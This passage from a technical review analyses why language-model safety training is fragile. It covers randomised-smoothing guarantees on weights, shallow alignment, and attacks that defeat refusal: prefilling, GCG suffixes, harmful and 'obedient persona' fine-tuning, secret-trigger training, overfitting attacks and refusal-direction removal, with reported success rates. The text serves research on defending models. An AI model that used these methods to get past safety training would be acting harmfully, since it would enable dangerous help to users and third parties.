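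The implicit weight change differs from a fine-tuning attack because ΔW depends on x. The model would need new weights for each token it writes, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all inputs. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no single fixed update can represent a context exactly, but they did find approximate ones. For a one-layer model, they computed the exact updates for up to 100 inputs and fitted a single update to all of them by least squares. As the number of inputs grew, the fitted update came closer to reproducing the effect of the context on new inputs. It is harder to say whether a fixed update could do the same for a jailbreak across a whole answer in a large language model.

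### Flat weights and confident mistakes

Robust weights protect inputs less than the exact formulas might suggest, because a small input change can grow as it passes through the network. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) studied this in image classifiers in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They begin with the linear version of the argument, in which an input change is equivalent to a weight change, and warn that it oversimplifies nonlinear networks.

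Their own analysis treats most of the network as a function that turns an image into a list of m features, and a final matrix w that turns the features into scores for k classes. Let M be the most by which the first part can stretch a small change, and r the minimum length of the feature vector. An input change of length δ then has the same effect as a change to w whose relative size is at most Mδ/r. At a minimum of the loss, this gives

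rise in loss ≤ (M²δ²/2r²)·κ + k·m·M⁶δ³/(24r³),

where κ measures how sharply the loss curves as w changes. A flatter loss has a smaller κ, which shrinks the first term. The second term remains even if κ is zero, so there is a limit to the protection that flatness can guarantee. That limit also depends heavily on the earlier layers, since doubling M cuts the guaranteed distance to a quarter. Walter and colleagues say that the bound isn't meant to be tight. Its main use is to show that flatness protects a neighbourhood around each input and nothing beyond it.

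They also found that a loss can be flat for an unhelpful reason. For these classifiers,

κ = ‖w‖² · ‖features‖² · Σ p(1 − p),

where the sum runs over the probabilities the model gives to each class. With two classes at 50% each, the sum is 0.5. At 99.9% and 0.1% it is 0.002, or 250 times smaller. The loss is therefore flat wherever the classifier is confident, even if it is wrong.

To isolate the effect of flatness, Walter and colleagues multiplied the final matrix of a trained network by factors from 0.25 to 50. The larger factors flattened the loss, and the loss barely rose under a weak attack. But multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so the flattened network should misclassify the same attacked images as before.

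They then followed a stronger attack step by step. The curvature rose as the image approached the boundary between two classes and fell almost to zero after it crossed, while the loss stayed high. The attack ended in a large flat region, which they call the "Uncanny Valley", where the model was confident and wrong.

A language model could behave similarly, refusing with near certainty before a jailbreak and complying with near certainty after it. Measuring flatness at either point wouldn't show how easy it is to move between them. Walter and colleagues' measure, κ, is also closer to the basin than to the worst-case direction, because it contains the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, which determines the average damage from small random noise. However, they tested only image classifiers, and they note that their reason for examining just the last layer fails for transformers, where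 attention can add curvature.

Chen and colleagues respond to this work in an appendix to their revision. The narrower form of their argument is compatible with the work because both are local. If a model withstands every change to its embedding matrix up to a certain size, it also withstands input changes that move the embeddings in the same way, but the argument doesn't cover larger changes. Measuring a basin with random noise doesn't establish even this condition, because the model may still fail in a direction that the noise didn't test. To protect against text jailbreaks, the guarantee would have to cover every direction and extend at least as far as the distance between one real token and another.

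## What a wide basin guarantees against fine-tuning and jailbreaks

Researchers measure a basin by moving a model's weights at random, while an attacker chooses the direction. A theorem shows that if a model keeps refusing when random noise is added to its weights, then a version that always runs with this noise must still mostly refuse after any sufficiently small change to its weights, even in the worst direction. Chen and colleagues use this theorem to argue that widening the basin would protect a model against both fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. The theorem is sound, but for the model they measured, it covers only changes much smaller than those real attacks make.

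### From noisy images to noisy weights

The technique, randomised smoothing, comes from image classification, where a change too slight for a person to see can make a network mislabel a photograph. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make many copies of a picture, add fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, and record the label an ordinary classifier gives it. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide margin, they can prove that no change to the picture below a certain length would alter the result.

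When there are two possible labels, the guaranteed length is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability of the winning label under noise. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1.28) ≈ 0.9. Φ⁻¹ reverses this, turning 0.9 back into 1.28.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier labelled 49% of test pictures correctly with a guarantee against changes of length up to 0.5. A change of that length could shift one pixel by 127 of its 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by four levels each. Guaranteeing against larger changes required more noise, which made the classifier less accurate. At length 3, it labelled only 12% of pictures correctly with a guarantee, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 44%, down from 67%. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially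 Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) raised the 49% to 56% by training the network on attacks aimed at the smoothed classifier.

The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it also works if the noise is added to the weights while the input stays fixed. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) used it this way in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*. They wanted to guarantee that a thief could not remove a watermark with small weight changes. A watermark here is a set of odd responses that an owner trains into a network to recognise stolen copies.

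Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to a language model's benchmark scores. Let s(θ) be the score of a model with weights θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let S(θ) be the average of s(θ + ε) over random noise ε. If S(θ) = p before someone changes the weights, then after any change δ of length r,

S(θ + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

### Why averaging limits the slope

The average S changes smoothly as the weights θ change, even if the score s jumps because a tiny change to the weights turns every refusal into compliance. S averages the scores of nearby settings of the weights, and a bell curve centred on θ determines how much each setting counts. Moving θ doesn't change the score of any setting, only how much each one counts, and the bell curve makes that change smooth.

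To put a number on this, take a direction u of length 1. Since only the bell curve moves, the slope of S along u depends on the derivative of the bell curve and not on the derivative of s:

slope of S along u = average of s(θ + ε) × (u · ε) / σ².

The slope is steepest if s is 1 wherever u · ε is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The quantity u · ε is a normal random number with standard deviation σ, and counting its negative values as zero gives an average of σ/√(2π). Dividing by σ² gives

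slope ≤ 1 / (σ√(2π)).

At σ = 0.003 the limit is 133, so moving the weights by 0.001 can lower the average score by at most 0.133.

Salman and colleagues prove a stronger limit by accounting for the starting score. The steepest case above requires a score of exactly 0.5, with half the noisy copies failing. If p = 0.9, only a tenth of them fail, and the average falls fastest if all these failures lie beyond a single flat boundary. That boundary must be 1.28σ away for a tenth of the noise to cross it. Moving the weights a distance r straight towards it leaves a gap of 1.28σ − r, so the share of copies that still succeed is Φ(1.28 − r/σ). Chen and colleagues use the general form of this bound, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

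Cohen and colleagues show that the bound is tight, because some function with the same p and σ loses exactly as much as the bound allows. Any stronger guarantee therefore requires more information about the model than p and σ.

### How far the guarantee reaches

For Qwen2.5-7B, the measured basin gives σ = 0.003 and a noise-averaged safety score of at least 0.9. The guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at

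r = 0.003 × 1.28 ≈ 0.0038.

The table shows the guaranteed score at several distances, and what that score would be if the model performed better under noise than the measurement established.

| Distance the weights move | p = 0.9 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.997 | 0.9996 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 0.071 (harmful training) | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

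The guarantee covers none of the training that Chen and colleagues measured. For p = 0.9, the guaranteed score is less than 10^−110 at the distance the weights moved during harmful training. Its ten steps averaged at least 0.0071 in length, nearly twice the distance at which the guarantee drops to 0.5. Even the gentler of the two Alpaca runs moved the weights by 0.25.

The revised paper gives a guaranteed radius of 0.01, which doesn't follow from p = 0.9. Keeping the score at 0.5 or above at that distance requires a p of about 0.9996, or roughly one failure in 2,300 noisy answers. The first version plots the bound for values of p up to 0.99999, so the 0.01 may come from one of those curves. The model might reach a p of 0.9996, but establishing that with 99% confidence would take about 10,700 noisy answers without a failure, compared with 44 for p = 0.9. Even a radius of 0.01 wouldn't cover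 the harmful training, which went seven times as far.

An appendix to the revision gives the noise as 0.03. This is probably a mistake, because the main text uses 0.003 and the basin's width of 251 is based on that value. If 0.03 were right, the guarantee would extend ten times as far, but the guaranteed score after harmful training would still be only 0.14.

The guaranteed distance is much smaller than the basin's width of 251 because random noise has a component of only about 0.003 along any one direction. Harmful training moves the weights 0.071 in a single direction, which is 24 times the noise component in that direction. Averaging over noise can hide small movements in that direction, but not one this large.

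Image classifiers have the same problem, but it is milder. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 numbers, so the noise behind the guarantee of 0.5 has a total length of about 97, or 200 times the guarantee. For Qwen the ratio is 65,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution pictures can tolerate more noise per pixel, which lets the guarantee grow. Larger language models also have wider basins, but the largest Qwen's was only about twice as wide. With p = 0.9, the basin would need to be 18 times as wide for the guaranteed score to stay at 0.5 after harmful training, and 7,000 times as wide to cover the harmful training in the first version of the paper.

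### The version for prompts

Chen and colleagues turn the guarantee for weights into one for prompts by treating each token replacement as a change to the embedding matrix. If an attacker replaces k tokens, and dᵢ is the distance between the old and new embeddings at the i-th replacement, the bound is the same as before with

r = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_k²).

Replacing a single token so that its embedding moves by 0.5 shifts the input by about 167σ. If p = 0.9, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at 1.28σ, so the basin would have to be 130 times as wide to cover even that one replacement. Replacing all 20 tokens of a suffix in this way shifts the input by about 2.2, or 745σ.

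The guarantee covers only swaps between tokens whose embeddings are nearly identical. In the first version, Chen and colleagues found that these tokens include some rarely used special tokens and many pairs that differ only by a leading space. Such swaps are of little use to attackers, because the model barely distinguishes between the tokens. The researchers conclude that most substitutions fall outside the guarantee and interpret this as a sign that current models are sensitive to their inputs, but a missing guarantee doesn't show that a swap changes the model's behaviour. Most single-word changes to a harmful request probably leave the refusal in place.

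Chen and colleagues exclude attacks that change tokenisation. A misspelling, for example, can split one token into three, so the old and new prompts no longer match token by token. The exclusion also covers most readable jailbreaks, which rewrite or lengthen the request. A suffix can still fit the formula if it is compared with a harmless suffix of the same number of tokens. Even then, the attack is not exactly equivalent to a weight change if a replaced token also appears elsewhere in the prompt or in the model's answer.

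Other researchers avoid embedding distances. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that Gaussian noise is ill-defined for tokens, which come from a fixed list with no values in between. *CluCERT* (2025) creates noisy copies of a sentence by masking random words and replacing them with words of similar meaning, then takes the most common classification. This suits attacks that alter a few words, since a guarantee can then depend on the number of altered words rather than how far each one moves an embedding. The smoothing guarantees for the GPT-4o and Llama 3 detectors of harmful prompts are also measured in tokens.

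Smoothing needs a fixed set of outcomes to average over, but a chatbot can write an unlimited number of different answers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and applies the guarantee to the class. Chen and colleagues do much the same with a safety detector that scores each answer above or below 0.5. Both guarantees depend on the classifier, so if it mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, the guarantee will apply to the wrong label.

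### Attackers who run the model themselves

The bound applies only to a model that runs with noise in its weights, and someone who downloads the weights can leave the noise out. Averaging over the noise can also hide a weakness. For example, a model with a single weight might refuse at every value of that weight except in a gap 0.00001 wide. With noise of 0.003, its average refusal rate never drops below 99.8%, because the noise almost always carries the weight out of the gap. An attacker who moves the weight into the gap and switches off the noise gets compliance every time.

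Harmful training also limits how large a weight change any guarantee can cover for the model without noise. It made Qwen stop refusing after moving the weights by 0.071, so a guarantee covering every weight change of that length would be false. Extending the guarantee that far would require a different model.

A developer also cannot limit how far an attacker moves the weights. Bansal and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of image classifiers that they had trained to carry watermarks. On one standard dataset, they could guarantee that a network would keep about half of its watermark responses if its weights moved a distance of no more than 1. The first pass of fine-tuning through the data moved them by about 2.9 at a low learning rate and by about 20 at a rate ten times higher. Across their tests, an attacker needed only 0.03 to 0.3 of a pass to leave the guaranteed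 region.

The watermarks often survived much longer than guaranteed. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on that dataset at a low learning rate, the smoothed network still gave every watermark response, while a network watermarked without noise gave 17%. On a harder dataset with a higher learning rate, fine-tuning removed the watermark completely. Training with noise can make a behaviour more durable than anyone can prove. But these attackers trained the networks to classify ordinary pictures, without knowing which images carried the watermark. Someone attacking refusal knows which behaviour to remove and can train directly against it.

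Smoothing also suits watermarks better than refusal because the owner runs the check. An owner who obtains a suspect model's weights can add the noise and run the test, whatever the thief wants. With refusal, the attacker runs the model and can leave the noise out.

A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own machines is in a better position than one that releases weights, because it can keep the noise on and limit how far training moves the weights. Chen and colleagues suggest restricting later training to a guaranteed region, and argue that a large model could still learn a lot within a small region. At present, the restriction would be severe. The guaranteed score reaches 0.5 when Qwen's weights have moved 0.0038, and Chen and colleagues' two Alpaca runs moved them 65 and about 800 times that far.

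Such a company would also have to decide how to run the noisy model. Averaging over many noisy copies requires running each one separately, so Chen and colleagues propose drawing the noise once and using that copy. To cover this case, they subtract Lσ√(2 log(1/δ)) from the bound, where δ is now the accepted probability of failure and L is the steepest slope of the original score. Nobody knows a useful value of L for a large network, and the point of smoothing was to avoid needing one. If the software always picks the most likely token and a judge gives 0 or 1, the score jumps as the weights change, so L is infinite and the adjusted bound guarantees nothing. A cruder argument still gives a guarantee for a single draw. If the average score over all draws is at least 0.9, then at most a fifth of the draws can score below 0.5, since otherwise they would pull the average under 0.9.

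### Training for a wider basin

Because the guaranteed distance is proportional to σ, a model that performed equally well under twice as much noise would have a guarantee that extended twice as far. Chen and colleagues designed a training method for this, the Gaussian-augmented optimiser. At each step, it adds random noise to the weights, computes the gradient at that noisy point, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. This lowers the average loss over noisy copies,

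average of −log p(x | θ + ε),

where x is a training text. Each step needs one gradient, as in ordinary training.

Chen and colleagues first tried the method on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, fine-tuning it for four passes through a collection of conversations. The fine-tuned model could still hold a basic conversation under noise that made the original incoherent, and in the first version of the paper they report that basins can easily grow fivefold. But the fine-tuned model performed about as well as a model trained only on the conversations, without pre-training. The method had widened the basin by erasing much of what the model had learned in pre-training. They concluded that the noise needs to be present from pre-training onwards.

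For the revision, they tested the method on a 127-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They compared it with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains against the worst nearby weights instead of random ones. After further training on Alpaca, the model trained with Gaussian noise had a loss of 3.37 on the original text, against 3.49 with ordinary training. It therefore gave the correct next token a probability about 13% higher on average, a modest gain for a very small model.

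Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of a related idea in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They pre-trained models with 20 to 150 million parameters using either SAM or AdamW, a standard training method, then fine-tuned them on code, mathematics, music and general instructions. In their main setting, fine-tuning on code raised the AdamW model's loss on its pre-training text by 0.5 and the SAM model's by 0.1, although both learned the new task equally well. SAM's advantage grew with longer pre-training, which made the AdamW models more fragile.

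SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for training, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only near the end. They took a one-billion-parameter model that had already trained on four trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with SAM. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the SAM model lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than a model that had continued with ordinary training. It also lost 40% less when they compressed each weight to four bits.

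How much a model forgets after a small change depends on how sharply the loss curves in the direction the weights move. Gaussian noise lowers the average curvature over all directions. Watts and colleagues expect SAM to do roughly the same when each step uses few examples, as theirs did. SAM on the full dataset instead targets the most sharply curved direction. Lowering the average helps if fine-tuning moves the weights in a fairly typical direction, but it may not reduce the curvature much in the few directions an attacker would choose.

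Both sets of experiments measure forgetting, and neither tests jailbreaks, harmful training or refusal. They are most relevant to harmless fine-tuning, which can weaken refusal by accident. A model that forgets less might keep more of its safety training, but this is uncertain because developers add refusal after pre-training, and a basin that protects general language ability may not protect a behaviour learned later.

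If the fine-tuning is harmful, however, a wide basin could help the attacker. The SAM models learned new tasks as well as the other models did and lost less of their existing capabilities. If the new task were answering harmful requests, a SAM model might comply as readily as the others and be more capable.

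## The explanation from shallow alignment

Chat models usually decline a harmful request in their first few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two of them 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers argue that safety training mainly adds these openings and leaves the model's later predictions much as they were. They call this shallow alignment and use it to explain both jailbreaks, which get the model past its usual opening, and fine-tuning attacks, which change the probability of that opening.

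### How far into an answer safety training reaches

To measure depth, Qi and colleagues paired each of the 330 requests with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5. They fed each pair to a chat model and to its base model, which has had no safety training, and compared the two models' predictions at every position k in the answer:

D_k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log [π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k)].

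Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models make identical predictions.

For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5. If they used natural logarithms, the tokens the chat model favours were typically six times as likely under the chat model as under the base model at the start, and 1.6 times as likely later.

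The profile alone doesn't show that safety training is unusually shallow. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who found that chat and base models also converge as an ordinary answer goes on.

Better evidence comes from forcing base models to begin with a refusal. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a forced opening, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who start to refuse usually keep refusing, so a developer can make it look safe by making a few refusal openings more likely.

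Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model more than how to start with a refusal. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers, and once these reliably start with a refusal, the model rarely produces a harmful beginning that could be penalised. A harmful answer has zero probability if its first token does, even if the rest would be certain to follow that token, so a test that only sends plain requests can't detect the problem.

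### Writing the opening for the model

Someone who runs a model can write the first words of its answer and let it continue, a technique called prefilling. This requires no gradients or changes to the weights. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate against Llama 2 was 42.1%. It rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with forty. The rate levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that Llama 2's safety training had some effect beyond the opening of its answers.

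Newer models are no better protected. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 23 kinds of opening with five variants of each, and counted an attack as successful only if two separate classifiers judged the answer seriously harmful. The best single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests with GLM-4.7 and more than 90% with four other large models. With all 115 openings, an attacker could get seriously harmful answers to nearly every request from most models. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

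Some of that success reflects the number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests when the researchers made each request 115 times without prefilling. Models that write out their reasoning before answering sometimes resisted better. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant and failed on 75% of requests even with every opening available. Openings tailored to a particular reasoning model worked better than generic ones.

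In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI report a more recent test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers began every reply with the same short opening, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. This is a particularly clear example of shallow alignment, because the model refused almost every request until someone else wrote the first words of its reply.

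Suffix attacks such as GCG aim for the same effect indirectly, by making an affirmative opening likely. Such an opening would achieve little if the model's probabilities for later tokens still favored a safe answer. Random sampling can also get past a refusal. Qi and colleagues sampled answers from Llama 2 under many settings and kept the most harmful answer to each request, which gave a success rate of 54.9%.

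### Why fine-tuning changes the opening first

Training on harmful answers produces the largest gradients at tokens to which the model assigns low probability. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's own logit has size 1 − p. This is 0.99 for a compliant first token with probability 0.01, but 0.1 for a later token with probability 0.9. A model that refuses at the start but would readily continue a harmful answer therefore learns mostly from the first few tokens.

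When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradient were largest for the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed the most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Shallow alignment may also explain why harmless training can weaken refusal. Chat models learn to begin helpful answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in many datasets go straight to the answer. Training on those examples produces large gradients at the first tokens, which may also disturb the openings of refusals. In one test, ten steps of training on dialogue summaries brought the harmful-answer rate to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps brought it only to 25.5%. With database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

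### Training a model to turn back

If shallow safety training causes these weaknesses, deeper training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They then trained Llama 2 to lower

−log π_θ(r | x, h_≤k),

where h_≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, as in ordinary safety training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The model thus learned to break off a harmful answer and refuse. The researchers also trained it on its own answers to harmless requests, so that it would stay useful. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

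The table gives attack success rates before and after this training. The last three rows show what happened when someone then fine-tuned each model.

| Attack or later training | Original Llama 2 | Trained to turn back |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
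| Fine-tuning on an obedient persona | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |

Prefilling almost stopped working, as the shallow alignment explanation predicts. GCG still succeeded about half as often as before, and harmful fine-tuning still broke most refusals. If shallow alignment were the whole problem, both attacks should have become much less effective. However, adding 256 examples to a finished model may not have made its safety training deep enough.

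The improvement might also have come from the extra refusals rather than the harmful beginnings. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* by training Llama 2 on the same safety data with and without harmful beginnings before the refusals. 25-token prefilling still succeeded 75.3% of the time after training on plain refusals, but 3.8% of the time when the refusals followed a harmful beginning, so the improvement depended on the harmful beginnings.

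### Holding the opening in place

Qi and colleagues' second intervention leaves the original safety training alone and restrains later fine-tuning. It replaces the usual loss with

−Σ_t (2/β_t) log σ( β_t log [π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t)] ),

where π_aligned is the model before fine-tuning, and β_t sets how firmly to restrain position t. At first, every token has its ordinary influence on training. As a token's probability rises above its original value, its influence shrinks. Once the probability has risen tenfold, the influence is about 2% of normal at β_t = 2 and 89% at β_t = 0.1. The researchers restrained the first five tokens strongly and the rest weakly. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common technique called warm-up.

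They tested this on Llama 2 and Gemma with three attacks: harmful examples, the obedient persona, and harmful examples with a secret trigger. These are the results for Llama 2, with two harmless datasets for comparison.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Warm-up only | Restraint and warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% |
| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 44.8% | 8.1% |
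| Secret trigger, when present | 90.9% | 80.5% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% |

For the harmless datasets, warm-up alone produced nearly all the improvement. This supports Kim and colleagues' argument that poor training settings cause much of the accidental damage. It's also consistent with Qi and colleagues' explanation, since warm-up shrinks the first steps, which did most of the damage.

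Harmful examples are a better test of the restraint because warm-up didn't help with them. When Qi and colleagues restrained every position weakly, the attack success rate was 86.2%. Strengthening the restraint on only the first five tokens lowered the rate to 4.6%. Strengthening it at every position lowered the rate to 0.5%, but the model then learned almost nothing from a mathematics dataset. So in these experiments, harmful training ended refusals largely by changing the first five tokens.

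The restraint can't stop an attacker who has the weights, because they can train with the ordinary loss instead. Even when the restraint works, harmful training may have changed how the model behaves later in the answer. A model that still begins with a refusal tends to continue it, which can hide those changes.

### Why safety training stays near the start

Lyu and colleagues trace the shallowness to that same tendency, which they call autoregressive consistency. Once an answer begins as a refusal, the base model already predicts the next words fairly well. Those words have a low loss and a small gradient, so safety training concentrates on the opening, just as harmful training does later.

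Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this. If the base model gives every later token in the training answers a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how fast the logits can change as the weights change. At ε = 0.01 this bound is 0.14C. But when they measured two Llama base models, the probabilities settled at around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which places no useful limit on the gradient. They point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many different words can continue the same thought. The measurements fit their explanation, but the theorem gives a useful bound only for models much more predictable than the ones they tested.

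Bach and colleagues also attribute shallow alignment to weak gradients at later positions. Part of their reasoning is doubtful, because they say that early tokens depend on shorter chains of computation, but a transformer passes every position through the same number of layers. Their experiment is more informative. They ran the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B alongside its base model and, at each generation step, lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. The success rate of four-token prefilling fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points.

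This method can only amplify differences that already exist between the two models. The chat model must therefore have kept some tendency to refuse after the prefilled words, though one too weak to affect the answer by itself, so "shallow" is a matter of degree. Bach and colleagues call the problem incomplete learning, and a training method based on the same idea reduced attack success by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models.

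### Attacks that leave the opening alone

Lyu and colleagues reasoned that if models tend to continue whatever they have started, harmful text should be able to redirect an answer at any point. They let a model begin a refusal, cut it off at a random position, and inserted the start of a harmful answer. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 then continued with harmful content more than 75% of the time. Even after a long refusal, inserting ten tokens could be enough to redirect the answer.

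Training Llama 2 to recover from a harmful opening only partly protected it. Inserting 100 harmful tokens into a refusal still succeeded 34.3% of the time, compared with 20.9% when they came at the start (prefilling). Lyu and colleagues then trained a model to recover from harmful text at the worst of 32 random positions in each refusal. This cut the insertion attack's success rate to 5.9% and left prefilling at 21.2%. GCG's success rate also fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, but the baseline was the original Llama 2, so some of that drop may come from the additional safety training.

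Whether a model refuses seems to be determined again at every token, and these results are hard to reconcile with the view that it is settled once, in the first few. The text already written usually has more influence on that outcome than safety training does. The opening differs from later tokens mainly because nothing precedes it in the answer.

Some fine-tuning attacks work even when the opening of the response is protected. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) tested a defence in which the original model writes the first 15 tokens and the fine-tuned model writes the rest. This defence blocks earlier attacks that use harmless data, including the obedient persona, because they change little beyond the opening. The paper then develops attacks that also change what comes after the opening, and these bypass such safeguards. This agrees with Leong and colleagues' finding that attacked models often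 became unsafe even after 50 tokens of refusal.

*Attack via Overfitting* (2025) describes an attack that defeats Qi and colleagues' restraint even when it is active throughout. Using only harmless questions, the attack first overfits the model and then trains it on normal, helpful answers, which makes it lose its tendency to refuse. With Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 92.11% of harmful requests. The restraint does little in the second stage because the original model would have given those helpful answers anyway. It protects the openings of answers only on the training examples, and the damage spreads to other requests. The attack therefore exposes a gap in the defence but doesn't contradict the claim that refusal depends heavily on the opening.

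### Using an early decision as a defence

An early decision can also be useful if the developer controls it. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to begin each turn by assessing the user's intent and writing a decision to comply or refuse before replying. They used reinforcement learning to reward the correct decision in conversations that build gradually towards a harmful request. Across five sets of such conversations, the average rate of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. The attacks were scripted in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the defence works against an attacker who adapts to it.

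Ma and colleagues also overwrote the decision to see whether it controlled the reply. Even before training, models always replied safely when the decision was set to "refuse", and they lost most of their safety when it was set to "comply". The trained models stayed much safer under a forced "comply", so training had changed the reply as well as the decision, and its effect was not purely shallow.

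This protection works only if the attacker can't write any of the model's answer. When Ma and colleagues added the beginning of a harmful reply after a decision to refuse, the untrained models lost most of their safety within a few tokens. The trained Llama model stayed safe for longer, but Qwen gained little from training, and every model became less safe as the harmful text got longer. Someone with the weights can add as much text as they like, so the method suits a hosted chatbot but gives an open-weight model much less protection.

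### Cause or symptom?

Shallow alignment is a convincing explanation for why prefilling works. The attacker controls the opening of the response, so the only remaining obstacle is the effect of safety training on later tokens. Training those tokens directly removed most of the weakness, while the same amount of ordinary safety training did not.

Suffixes and persuasive prompts need a further explanation, because an attacker who uses them can't set the model's first word directly. Shallow alignment explains why changing that word is often enough, but not why a prompt can change it. A model could have very shallow safety training and still refuse from the first word, however a harmful request is phrased. Such a model would fail under prefilling but resist every jailbreak written as an ordinary prompt.

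Fine-tuning falls between the two. The restraint experiment shows that changes to the opening can account for most of a successful attack, yet the model trained to turn back still gave harmful answers to about half of requests after harmful fine-tuning. Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to prefilling either. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) used prefilling to break models protected by TAR and SEAM, two defences against fine-tuning. A single property, depth, can't easily explain both results.

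The shallowness itself arises because developers train models on examples that never return to safety after a harmful start, and because models tend to continue what they have begun. The model's choice of first token also has earlier causes. Leong and colleagues found an internal signal of harmfulness in Llama 2 that is present before the model writes a word, and the persona attack made the model comply without disturbing that signal.

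## The explanation from internal directions

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in the activations a chat model computes while reading a prompt largely controls whether it refuses. Models answered harmful requests when the researchers removed the activations' component along that direction, and refused harmless ones when they increased it. This could help explain both kinds of attack, because someone can remove the component while the model runs or get exactly the same result by editing the weights.

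### Finding the direction

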